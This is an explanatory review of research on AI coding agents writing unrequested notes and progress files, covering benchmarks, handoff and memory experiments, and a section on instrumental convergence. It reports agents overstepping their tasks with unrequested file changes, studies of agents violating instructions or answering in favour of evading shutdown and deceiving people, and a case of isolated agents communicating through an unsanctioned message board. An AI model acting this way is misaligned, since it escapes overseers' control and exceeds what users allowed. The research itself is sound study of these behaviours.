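Claude Code's system prompt once had a stricter rule, which Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes: "Don't create planning, decision, or analysis documents unless the user asks for them". Claude was supposed to work from the conversation instead of intermediate files. For newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic removed this rule along with more than 80% of the system prompt, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

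Presumably this rule was written because Claude had produced such documents unasked. The rule also makes Claude Code a poor place to look for spontaneous notes, because a low count may only mean that the model obeyed. The same guide that suggests cleaning up scratch files also includes a prompt telling Claude to save its progress before the context window refreshes. The number of files an agent leaves behind therefore depends heavily on which of these passages the developer used.

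### No count of notes alone

No published study appears to count the notes that agents write without being asked. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested four coding agents on small tasks in real software projects and marked a run if the agent left behind any unrequested file. Files the agent deleted before finishing did not count.

| Agent | Model | Writing code | Managing files | Running and testing code |
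|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 0% | 0.5% | 41% |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0% | 1% | 5.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 21% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 10.3% | 6.5% | 78% |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.8% | 4% | 37% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7% | 2% | 79% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers also ran in the first three agents, never exceeded 14.5%.

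How often a model leaves unrequested files depends heavily on the harness. When running and testing code, the same Qwen model left them in 5.5% of runs in smolagents and 78% in OpenHands. So the 79% for Claude Code can't be attributed to Sonnet 4.5 alone, particularly as the study didn't run that model in any other agent. The high figures in the last column are also weak evidence about notes, because Do and colleagues describe these files as test and drafting scripts, and their testing tasks allow the agent to create a separate test program when it needs one.

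The low figures are more useful because they set an upper limit. If Sonnet 4.5 left unrequested files of any kind in 4.7% of the tasks that asked it to write code, it left unrequested notes in at most 4.7% of them. So in short tasks, the model either rarely takes notes or deletes them before it finishes. The version of Claude Code in the study may also have included the rule against planning documents, which would have lowered the count.

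In a further test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding general rules about staying within the task did not help. The share of runs with unrequested files rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.6% in smolagents and from 6.4% to 7.2% in OpenHands. Giving the agent special editing tools and only the rules relevant to each task reduced the share to 0.3% in smolagents and 2.2% in OpenHands. Anthropic recommends a specific clean-up instruction rather than general rules like these, so the result doesn't show that its advice fails.

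Other studies from 2026 mix notes with different things or leave them out:

- *SNARE* (2026) covers 10,000 runs with 20 combinations of agent and model. It found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of harmless tasks, but the score combines unrequested file changes with other kinds of overreach.
- *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a grading guide that apparently exempts scratch files in suitable places, so it would miss most notes by design.
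- *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) looked at successful code changes that were longer than the human solution. Two language models acting as judges found excessive documentation in roughly 20–30% of them, but this can include comments and descriptions inside the code.
- *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) collected 85 plan files from 10 public projects. It searched folders that coding tools use for plans, and so it can't show how many plans were unrequested or how many were stored elsewhere.

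Counting notes would not be hard. Researchers could take runs like those of Do and colleagues, sort the leftover files into notes, scripts and tests, and record the files the agent deleted during each run. They would need to include some tasks long enough to fill the context window to learn anything about Cognition's observation.

### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that the model is imitating the software projects it was trained on. Many of these contain changelogs, summaries and plans, so the model may write such files because well-kept projects have them, whether or not it will ever read them.

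Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on tasks longer than its context window. If it rewarded the model for finishing them, runs with useful notes would have succeeded more often, and training would have made note-taking more common. Cognition holds this view, but added that the training had not yet made the behaviour reliable. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation.

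The model may also infer during a task that its context window is filling up and that it will lose the earlier text, so it writes down what it will need. This note-taking should change with the model's beliefs about its situation, unlike a habit from imitation or training.

| Explanation | If notes are useless | If no reset is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human engineers | The model still writes them wherever a human project would have them | Little change |
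| Training on tasks longer than the window | The model still writes them when the situation resembles its training | Fewer notes if the window looks roomy, but some out of habit |
| Reasoning in the moment | The model stops once it realises they are useless | The model stops once it believes this, except for notes to the user |

The file names are consistent with the model imitating human projects, where CHANGELOG.md is a common file that people usually read to find out what changed between versions. But imitation alone does not explain why the model wrote more as its context window filled up. Human engineers have no context window, but they do write handover notes at the end of a shift, and a model might treat a nearly full window as a similar moment.

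The timing fits both training and reasoning better. Do and colleagues found few extra files in their short tasks, which is also consistent with this, because those tasks would rarely bring a model close to its limit. This is weak evidence, though, since engineers also don't write a summary after finishing a single function.

The poor quality of the notes is harder to reconcile with careful reasoning. A model that expected to lose the conversation should have saved the task in full, yet Sonnet 4.5 paraphrased it and left parts out. Spending more tokens on a summary than on the problem is also strange for an agent that expects to run out of them. The model may have reasoned badly, as it did when it misjudged its remaining space, but writing too many notes that contained too little looks more like a habit that training had only partly shaped.

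*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how such a habit can arise. Agents answered questions about whole books, far too long for their context windows, and could call a tool to save notes. GPT-5.5 never used the tool on a test set of 337 questions, although the system prompt described it, so it had nothing to carry forward each time the harness removed the earlier history. GLM-5.3, a large open model, produced no valid notes in 12,000 trial runs. A valid note had to cover new work and not repeat an earlier note.

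This counts against the idea that a capable model will see on its own that it needs notes and write them. It isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.5 also struggled with other parts of the harness and gave its answer in the required format in only 21.4% of runs. A model that has trouble with an unfamiliar interface may fail to use a tool that would help it. The harness was also very different from a coding agent with an ordinary file system.

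The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, in several ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. With this method alone, the model almost completely stopped carrying its work across windows within 20 training steps, even though the reward included a bonus for valid notes. The researchers attribute this to the model writing good notes too rarely at the start for training to strengthen the habit.

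The result changed when they first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 successful runs to which GLM-5.3 had later added notes. After imitation alone, the model restarted its context too often and accumulated errors. Reinforcement learning then removed the excess restarts and kept the useful ones.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 57.5% |
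| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 66.3% |

The middle stage, with many notes that don't work very well, resembles Cognition's description of Sonnet 4.5. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 had learned to take notes but had too little training on tasks where poor notes led to failure. This is only an analogy, because Qwen3-8B is far smaller than Sonnet 4.5, the task was reading books, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not tested whether the result holds for software.

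The experiment also shows that imitation can supply a behaviour that training on long tasks then improves, so the two are compatible. But the model imitated another model's notes, so the result doesn't show that models pick up the habit from human engineers. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether they do.

The most likely explanation for what Cognition saw is a trained habit that depends on how full the context window seems, though some reasoning may have contributed in individual runs. One way to test this is to compare models. Anthropic's documentation lists Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 among the models that can track their remaining tokens, but not Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 takes just as many notes near the end of its window, awareness of the remaining space can't be the main cause.

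Researchers could build a better test from Cognition's trick by giving copies of the same model the same long task and the same usable window, but telling half of them that they have a million tokens and the other half that they have 200,000. They would also tell some copies in each half that the harness stores the whole conversation and can return any part of it. If the model reasons about its needs, knowing about the stored conversation should greatly reduce the notes it writes for itself. If note-taking is a habit tied to the window, the notes should change mainly with the stated number of tokens. If it is pure imitation, neither piece of information should affect them.

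### Notes and instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to favour the same means, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. It matters for AI safety because an agent with a harmless goal might still resist shutdown or acquire more power than its users intended. Saved notes seem to fit the thesis well. An agent building a compiler and one playing Pokémon have different goals, but both do better if they remember what they have tried.

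*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) describes the instrumental convergence thesis as the claim that capability and goal-directedness may make such behaviour useful under some conditions. It also cites critics who argue that agents with different goals will often need different means, and that shared drives may appear later or matter less than the usual account suggests. Note-taking is one of the easier cases for the thesis because almost every long task benefits from memory.

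A model with a trained habit of writing notes would produce the same files as one that chose to write them as a means to its goal. Alparslan and colleagues asked a language model 76 questions about situations such as evading shutdown or deceiving people, and recorded how often it gave instrumental answers. They similarly point out that such an answer doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal.

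The share of instrumental answers also changed during training. It was 25% before an intermediate stage that trained the model on preferred answers, rose to 46% early in the reinforcement learning that followed, and fell to 12% by the end. The 46% figure is especially uncertain because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point. Still, the same model gave very different answers to the same questions at different stages of training, so it is risky to infer a general tendency of capable agents from one model's behavior.

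Unhelpful notes are evidence that Sonnet 4.5 wrote them out of habit, because an agent that writes notes only to reach a goal should stop when they stop being useful. Cognition's examples of summaries that took more effort than the work itself therefore weaken the case that the model was pursuing its goal in a calculated way. They don't rule it out, because the model may have believed the notes would help. It underestimated how much context it had left, and it may not have known that Devin would preserve its history.

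The habit may still exist because notes are useful for many goals. If training rewards success on many kinds of long tasks, it could favour note-taking in all of them, and the model would acquire this convergent behaviour without reasoning about it. This would support some versions of the thesis. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues complicates the argument, because reinforcement learning alone did not produce note-taking even though notes improved the results by almost nine percentage points.

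A better test would vary how useful the behaviour is and see whether the agent responds. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this for command-line agents, and also varies monitoring, permission and the clarity of the instructions. Instrumental behaviour appeared in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1% after adjustment. But a run counted only if the agent violated an instruction, which is more serious than note-taking.

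We can learn little from Devin's notes about the risks the thesis describes, mainly because there was no such conflict. The model wrote text files in a project folder where it had permission to write, and the user could read or delete them. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, described a more relevant case, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

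Claude Code's old rule against planning documents would have been good for a stricter test of note-taking. Habit would be a less convincing explanation if a model kept writing notes despite the rule, hid them from the user, and did so mainly when it expected to lose its context, but Cognition reports nothing of this kind.

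## Experiments on resuming an unfinished task

Cognition did not report a comparison between Sonnet 4.5's notes in Devin and no notes. Other researchers have since made comparisons of that kind on smaller tasks by interrupting an agent mid-task, or hiding part of its record, and measuring how well the work continues.

### A half-finished repository with and without notes

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had one agent take over work that another had left unfinished. The first agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues in Python projects with tests that check each fix. The tasks were rated as taking between 15 minutes and four hours.

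The researchers stopped the first agent at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the next test or build result, and after its first edit in response to a failure. This gave them 181 frozen repositories. A fresh agent then took over each one with the code alone, or with the code plus the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields for changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The researchers used three models as successors, for a total of 2,172 runs.

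| Record besides the code | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% solved, 99 events | 42.5% solved, 49 events | 34.3% solved, 175 events |
| Full log | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Free-form summary | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool, and the table gives the median. Both kinds of notes reduced the number of events by 20–46%. The share of solved tasks rose by only 1.1 to 10.5 percentage points, a statistically significant gain only for Devstral. That significance may be slightly overstated, because the calculation resamples individual runs even though up to three starting points came from the same task.

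The overall rates also include 61 repositories in which the first agent had already solved the task, so the successor only had to leave the fix alone. In the 110 repositories where the first agent had neither solved the task nor broken anything, successors given only the code finished 13.6–23.6% of tasks, depending on the model. The best type of record raised the range to 23.6–28.2%, though notes slightly lowered Gemma's rate on these tasks.

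Records helped most when the successor took over after the first agent had responded to a failure. A successor with only the code can't tell which test failed or why the first agent made its last edit. In these cases, records raised the share of solved tasks by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. There were only 31 such cases, so these gains amount to four tasks for Qwen and six for Devstral.

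After the interruption, the first agent's model wrote the notes on request, using its log, and software filled in fields such as the last test command. The token counts exclude this step, but it probably used few tokens compared with the savings. The median opening prompt with the full log was 87,000 characters, or roughly 22,000 tokens, while the free-form summary reduced Qwen's median prompt-token use from 1.63 million to about 600,000. Qwen's totals count the same text again each time the harness sends it to the model.

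Every successor solved at least as many tasks with the full log as with either kind of note, and resuming from the log took the fewest events. So for short tasks, a record that the harness keeps automatically may be better than anything the agent writes. On longer jobs, though, the log becomes too long to read.

### Switching between unfinished tasks

The successors in that experiment started with an empty context window. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead kept one agent in a continuous conversation and interrupted its task with other work. The benchmark has 200 main tasks from 19 Python repositories, each divided into several requests based on the project's real issues and code reviews. In the control session, the agent receives these requests one after another. In the switched session, it also receives requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same repository before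 it finishes the main one.

Every task has its own copy of the code on disk, so switching tasks doesn't erase or mix up files. The main task's requests and tests are the same in both sessions, and only its final result counts.

| Model and harness | Uninterrupted | Switched | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 |
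| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |

The agents' average solve rate was 11.5 percentage points lower when they had to switch. When asked to submit its main task, one agent planned to collect the changes from all five copies of the code. Another added a later extension but left an earlier requirement unfinished.

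Some of the gap may have other causes. A switched session contains far more work, and each session allowed at most three continuations after a timeout, so some agents may have run out of time without losing track of anything. Chang and colleagues also chose the main tasks partly based on earlier runs, so the gap could be different on ordinary tasks.

The average gap was smaller when the other tasks changed files in the same folders (8.1 points) than when they didn't (14.9 points). Perhaps the agent learned something useful from the neighbouring files, but the two groups contain different main tasks, so this is only a correlation.

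The researchers then built a module for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and tested it in two steps. The first selects the parts of the conversation that belong to the current task and hides the rest. The second adds a short written summary of each task's goal, constraints, progress and pending work. The harness has an auxiliary model write these summaries after the fact; by default, this is the same model that does the coding.

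In switched sessions, selecting the history raised DeepSeek's result from 31.5% to 42.5%, and adding the summaries raised it to 47.0%. GLM-5.3's result rose from 43.0% to 46.5% and then to 48.5%. The whole module added 15.5 points for DeepSeek and 5.5 for GLM-5.3, almost closing the gap for both models. The summaries accounted for 4.5 and 2.0 of these points, or nine and four tasks out of 200. In uninterrupted sessions, the summaries changed the result by half a point or less.

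So hiding irrelevant text helped more than writing down the state of each task. A developer could get much of the same benefit by opening a separate session for each task. The benchmark doesn't test this, and the agent might then need notes to carry what it learned about the repository from one session to another.

### Hiding the progress record

In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) tested progress records by hiding them from an agent. The agent used Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, such as editing slides or filling in a lab report. The CarryOn system replaces old parts of the conversation with progress records and a list of current goals, constraints and open problems. The progress records describe finished work and where to find it, for example a half-edited presentation or exchange rates the agent has already looked up.

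The harness again writes the record. Separate calls to the same model write both parts, and software checks them before the old history leaves the context window. The researchers hid each part in turn on a random sample of 40 tasks.

| Version | Agent calls per task | Cost per task | Fully solved | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CarryOn | 282 | $20.55 | 22.5% | 55.9% |
| Progress records hidden | 349 | $25.14 | 25.0% | 44.6% |
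| Goals and open problems hidden | 274 | $18.33 | 17.5% | 44.0% |

Without the progress records, the agent made 23.8% more calls, which fits the researchers' view that it had to recover or repeat earlier results. The partial score, which gives credit for incomplete work, fell by 11.3 points. The agent fully solved ten of the 40 tasks without the records and nine with them, a difference too small to be meaningful. The partial score is probably the better measure because it uses more of the information from each run.

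When the goals and open problems were missing, the agent didn't make more calls, but the partial score dropped slightly more, by 11.9 points. An agent can notice that a finished result is missing and produce it again, but it may have nothing to remind it of a lost requirement, so it stops too early. Cognition saw something similar when Sonnet 4.5's notes left out parts of the task.

The 11.3-point drop from hiding the records overstates the benefit of adding notes to an ordinary agent. CarryOn had already removed the history that the records replaced, so hiding them took away the agent's main account of its finished work. The ordinary agent, which kept its full history, had a partial score of 50.3% on the same tasks, 5.6 points below the complete system. With an ordinary summary in place of the old history, the score was 44.9%, lower than with the full history.

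### How an edit makes a correct note false

A note about code can be right when the agent writes it and wrong ten minutes later, because the agent's own job is to change the code. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StateTape*, illustrate this with a function called `load_config`. The names below are theirs, while the function bodies are invented:

```python
# Before the edit
def load_config(path):
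    return read_json(path)

# After the edit
def load_config(path):
    config = yaml_io.load(path)
    if "port" not in config:
        raise ConfigError("port is missing")
    return config
```

Suppose the agent reads the first version of `load_config` and writes in its progress file that the function reads JSON and doesn't raise an error when settings are missing, so `start_server` can call it safely. It also records that the test for `start_server` passes. It then changes `load_config` to read YAML and raise an error when the port is missing. The first note is now false, and the test result no longer applies, even though `start_server` and its test haven't changed.

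If the context resets at this point, the agent reads the old note in its next session and sees no reason to change `start_server`. The program then crashes as soon as someone starts it without a port setting. The false notes in the Pokémon runs were mostly wrong from the start, but this one was correct when written, so checking it more carefully then would not have helped.

StateTape detects such changes as the agent makes them. It keeps a map of all functions, methods and classes in the project and the calls between them. When the agent edits a file, StateTape logs the functions that changed and finds everything in the context window that the edit could have made false. A small manager model decides the unclear cases. In the example, StateTape replaces the old copy of `load_config`, removes `read_json` because nothing calls it any more, and adds `start_server` and `yaml_io.load`, which the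 agent will need next.

*MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a record when the agent is about to reuse it. The system stores each finished piece of work with the state of the repository at the time and the files, functions and tests involved. It also records whether later work verified, corrected or replaced that work. Before returning a stored test result, it compares the test and its recorded dependencies with the current code. If the test depends on `load_config`, for example, and `load_config` has changed, MemTrace withholds the old result and the agent has to run the test again.

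MemTrace also uses the links between records to catch the opposite mistake. After a context refresh, an agent might find an old test failure in its notes and start repairing a bug it has already fixed. The failure's links to the later repair and the passing test show that it is out of date.

Yu and colleagues measured how much outdated material an ordinary agent holds by running Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 48 long tasks and examining 403 moments when it was about to edit. On average, the agent held 5,900 tokens of material before its first edit and 28,600 after its thirtieth. Overall, 73.4% of this material was not needed for the rest of the task. Stale material made up most of the unneeded part and about 53% of the total.

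These were mostly copies of code and tool output, not notes. An outdated copy in the conversation is also less dangerous than an outdated note in a file, because the conversation usually still contains the edit that made the copy outdated. After a reset, the agent sees the note without the edit.

StateTape and MemTrace both improved results on coding benchmarks. StateTape solved the largest share of tasks in every comparison, across six coding agents and three benchmarks. With a DeepSeek model in Codex, MemTrace gained 21.2 points on DeepSWE (113 tasks) and 17.8 points on SWE-Milestone (98 milestones from seven software projects). It gained 4.4 points, or two tasks, on SWE-EVO (46 tasks).

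Catching stale records may not explain all of StateTape's gains, because its map also helps the agent find code it hasn't read yet. Xu and colleagues report from ablations of MemTrace that storing the history was not enough by itself, and that the links between records and the comparison with the current code both contributed.

Neither system would detect the false sentence in an ordinary progress file, because the file doesn't link the sentence to `load_config`. A developer could add a crude link by having the agent write the current git commit and the relevant file names next to each note. A script could then mark every note whose files have changed since that commit. It would also mark many notes that are still true, but rereading their files wastes less time than acting on a false note.

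Some notes can become outdated even if the agent edits nothing. An outside service may change its behaviour, or another program may take the port the agent had planned to use. A false note can also become true again when the agent undoes a failed change, so it's safer to mark an old note as doubtful than to delete it.

### Records organised by subtask

A harness can also organise a long history by subtask. In *Spine*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the agent declare when it starts a subtask and submit a short result when it finishes. The harness arranges the subtasks in a tree. It keeps the full history of each unfinished subtask in the context window and replaces the history of each finished one with its result.

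An agent updating a parser may stop to check whether the program still compiles, which can involve reading files, running the compiler and making small repairs. Afterwards, the agent needs only one line about the check, stating that the relevant parts compile, but it still needs the details of the unfinished parser. An ordinary summary may shorten the check and the parser work equally. In one run with such a summary, the agent inspected nine source files, lost the details when the harness shortened the history, and then reread parts of seven of them.

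The agent chooses the subtasks and writes the results in this record because the interface prompts it to. The harness stores everything and selects what goes into the model's context.

With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Spine completed 19 of the 98 milestones in SWE-Milestone, compared with 14 for ordinary Codex, and cost 32.4% less. A version that delegated subtasks to other agents completed 17, but Spine cost 73.7% less than that version. The five-milestone difference between Spine and ordinary Codex could easily be due to chance, but Spine also raised the benchmark's overall score by 11.8% and improved results with two other models in a different harness.

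Xiang and colleagues also compared Spine with AgentDiet, which trims redundant or outdated text from the history without tracking subtasks. Spine scored 16.7% higher and cost 58.1% less. These percentages imply that AgentDiet scored below ordinary Codex and cost about 60% more. Trimming can cost more than it saves if the agent has to reread files, or if the provider can no longer reuse its stored computation for the beginning of the prompt. The comparison favours organising records by subtask, but the two systems differ in other ways. A cleaner test would compare Spine with a version that presents the same short results as a flat list.

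### Tests of plans and to-do lists

Anthropic never published a run of its web harness without the feature list, so the closest test of a plan file is *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its system repeats a cycle in which a planner writes a development document, a developer carries it out, and a tester reports on the result. All three are the same model with different instructions, so the agent writes the plan because the harness requires it.

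The researchers ran the ablation on 45 tasks, each of which was to build a complete video game. They used Codex with GPT-5.5 and three cycles per game. A benchmark scores the games from 0 to 100.

| Version | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.5 | 8.4 million |
| First plan kept for all three cycles | 63.4 | 7.6 million |
| New plans, but without earlier test reports | 65.2 | 7.5 million |
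| New plans, but code rebuilt from nothing each time | 63.7 | 11.1 million |

Keeping the first plan lowered the score by 8.1 points, and the full system did better on all 45 tasks. But the developer sees the test reports only through the next plan, so freezing the plan also cuts off that feedback. The second ablation, which wrote new plans without the reports, helps to separate the two effects. It scored 1.8 points higher than the frozen plan, and adding the reports gained another 6.3, so most of the benefit of updating the plan came from the test results in it.

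All of these versions use a plan, but the scores after the first cycle come close to a comparison with and without one. The tester can't have influenced the game by then, because it reports only after the developer has finished. Codex scored 59.7 with the planner and 49.6 in an ordinary run, and the planner run used only 11% more tokens. It also did slightly better than an ordinary session that continued for three rounds, which scored 58.2 and used more than twice as many tokens.

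In the same comparison, MiniMax-M3 gained 6.9 points in a harness called Pi, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.7 in OpenCode. So the benefit depends heavily on the model, the harness or both. The developer was also instructed to test before and after each change, which may account for some of the gain.

In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), adding a module that keeps an agent's state in files raised the score from 73.0 to 75.6 on SWE-bench and from 44.4 to 58.3 on OSWorld, the earlier version of the desktop benchmark. The OSWorld percentages fit a sample of 36 tasks, which would make the gain five tasks. The gain may be smaller on coding because the repository already holds much of what the agent needs, while a desktop task leaves less of a record.

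The largest gain claimed for a to-do list comes from a vendor, ForgeCode. Its *Benchmarks Don't Matter* reports that its coding agent skipped the optional to-do tool when a problem became difficult. ForgeCode then made the list compulsory for tasks with several steps and treated any failure to use it as a fault. It reports that the pass rate rose from 38% to 66%. Other changes may have contributed, because this was one of a series of fixes to a commercial product and there was no controlled comparison. The observation that the agent ignored an optional tool is more useful, and GPT-5.5 did the same with the note tool in the experiment on reading books.

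### Notes the agent writes while it works

The experiments on interrupted work show that stored progress is useful, but in most of them the agent doesn't have to decide what to store.

| Experiment | Who decides when to write | Who writes the content |
|---|---|---|
| *Handoff Debt* | The researchers, after the interruption | The first agent's model, from its full log |
| *Switch-SWE* module | The harness | An auxiliary model |
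| CarryOn | A separate tracking model | A separate compiling model |
| *Harness-of-Harness* | The harness, once per cycle | The planner and the tester |
| Spine | The agent | The agent, at the end of each subtask |

An agent that keeps its own progress file has a harder job, because it has to interrupt its work and write before it knows what a later session will need. A harness-written record may therefore help more than the agent's own notes. But an agent may also write down a suspicion or a reason that never appears in its log, so a separate model reading the log could not recover it.

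The agents on the simulated island did write their own notes, and the notes clearly helped, but the agents then received new goals and never had to continue a half-finished program. The coding tasks in *Handoff Debt* were also small enough that an agent can often finish them in a single session. Nobody has yet measured how much a progress file helps on the third day of a project.

The method of KC and Budathoki would need only a few changes to test this. Researchers could let the first agent keep a progress file while it works, freeze the repository, and delete the file from half the copies before a new agent takes over. A third group could get a note written afterwards from the log. If half the first agents had no instruction to keep notes, the experiment would also show how often agents write them unprompted and whether those notes are any good. Researchers would have to count the tokens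 the first agent uses to write notes, since a harness can't hide that token use from an agent that writes as it works.

Such a test would need about 400 matched pairs to have an 80% probability of detecting a gain of five percentage points. This assumes that runs with and without a summary have different outcomes as often as Qwen's did, at 23 of the 181 starting points. *ContinuityBench*, a framework that interrupts agents on existing benchmarks and varies how much information they get when they resume, could supply many of the starting points. Measuring the saving in effort would take far fewer runs, because that effect was much larger.

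## Experiments on reusing notes in later work

In the experiments on interrupted tasks, a note could save the next agent from repeating finished work. When notes carry over to a new attempt or a different task, the agent has nothing to resume, so any gain has to come from facts it learned earlier. The agents on the simulated island gained a lot this way because they had recorded how to make new cubes before anyone asked them to build towers. Comparable experiments on software have found much smaller gains, and some have found none.

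### The same tasks twice

*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from Meta and Harvard. The harness logs every session in full, and a separate note-taking agent later turns the log into long-term notes in Markdown files. These notes are "ordered" on the scale of prompting, since writing them is the second agent's whole job. The note-taking agent is also meant to record failures, such as error messages and abandoned approaches, so that a later session with the same error can look up what helped.

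One published example comes from a task on Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The notes directory has a `projects` folder for facts about Open Library, a `shared` folder for general programming lessons, and a README that serves as an index. One note is about Infobase, the system the project uses to search its records. Infobase treats an asterisk as a wildcard, so a search for an author called "John*" also finds John Smith. The note gives the remedy in code:

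```python
escaped_name = author["name"].replace("*", r"\*")
```

It adds that surname searches should keep their wildcards, and it lists the file that contains `find_author()` and the file with its tests.

The researchers ran the coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of large issues from real software projects. The note-taking agent wrote notes for 151 tasks and skipped sessions where it found nothing worth keeping. The coding agent then attempted those 151 tasks again, each time with the notes from its earlier attempt.

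| Average | First pass | Second pass, with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 64 | 61 |
| Tokens per task | 104,000 | 93,000 |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 54.4% |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the notes contain reusable knowledge. The 11% saving in tokens gives this some support, but the gain of 1.4 percentage points is only about two of the 151 tasks and could be due to chance. If chance alone changed the outcome of 15 tasks between passes, the totals would typically differ by three or four.

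A larger problem is that the notes were reused on the same tasks. The Open Library note names the function to change and includes code for the fix, so on a second attempt at the same issue it is closer to a worked solution than to general knowledge of the project. Developers do sometimes restart a failed task from the original code, and the experiment fits that case, but it can't show whether the rule about asterisks would help an agent with a different Open Library issue.

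These notes saved surprisingly little, considering how much they reveal. Perhaps the agent still had to open the files, make the edit and run the tests, and these steps took most of the turns. The notes may also have passed on mistakes. The first attempt had failed on 47% of the tasks, and a note-taking agent that doesn't know whether the hidden tests passed can easily record a wrong solution as a lesson.

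Some of the saving may not come from the notes. The note-taking agent chose the 151 tasks after seeing the first sessions. If it found more to write about in sessions that had gone unusually badly, a second attempt would probably have been shorter even without notes. The paper also specifies that the first pass ran without context editing, which removes old material from the context window, but doesn't specify whether the second did. A second pass with an empty notes directory would have shown how much the results change without notes.

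The token figures appear to cover only the coding agent, although the note-taking agent has to read a whole session to write its notes. If that reading takes a hypothetical 50,000 tokens, then at a saving of 11,000 tokens per attempt, the total saving exceeds it only on the fifth reuse. An agent will seldom attempt the same issue five times, but it may well work on fifty issues in the same project. A fairer test would use notes from half of a project's tasks on the other half.

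If such a test showed that the notes were unhelpful, the developers could still write better ones from the stored logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the original record is kept unaltered and a separate program extracts notes from it for a stated purpose.

The Confucius agent also keeps files during a task, such as `todo.md` and `analysis.md`, and summarises its history when the context window fills up. A test on a sample of 100 tasks measured only the combined effect of these two features. They raised the share of tasks solved from 42.0% to 48.6% with Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 51.0% to 51.6% with Sonnet 4.5. The sample leaves out tasks that the agent couldn't finish without them, often because it ran out of context, so the true gain is probably larger.

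In another comparison, Wong and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the summaries. Sonnet 4 solved 26 of 50 long tasks when it summarised its own history, and 22 when the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the summaries in the same format and at a similar length. The difference of four tasks could be due to chance. Haiku's summary of one task described the request only as replacing fatal errors with returned ones, and left out the purpose, which was to make the login command work in test environments. Cognition found similar omissions in Sonnet 4.5's own notes.

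### Anthropic's figures for memory

Anthropic introduced its memory tool in September 2025 together with context editing, which deletes old tool results as the context window fills up. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline on an internal set of multi-step search tasks, and that adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%.

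If both figures are relative to the same baseline, the memory tool raised the score about 8% above what context editing achieved alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). In that case, most of the improvement came from deleting old text. Similarly, when agents switched between coding tasks, hiding irrelevant history helped more than written summaries. Anthropic doesn't report the baseline score, the number of tasks, or a result for the memory tool alone. The baseline may also be unusually weak, since agents without context editing ran out of context and failed in a separate test of 100-turn web searches. The memory tool has a built-in instruction to take notes, so its share of the gain includes the effect of that instruction.

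Anthropic published scores for Opus 4.5 with and without memory on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which an agent answers difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. The model scored 67.6% without memory and 72.9% with it, a reduction of about one-sixth in failures. Other tools may have contributed to the gain. In a version of the test with more computation, scores varied a lot depending on which tools the model had, and the model's system card has an appendix on a "new context tool".

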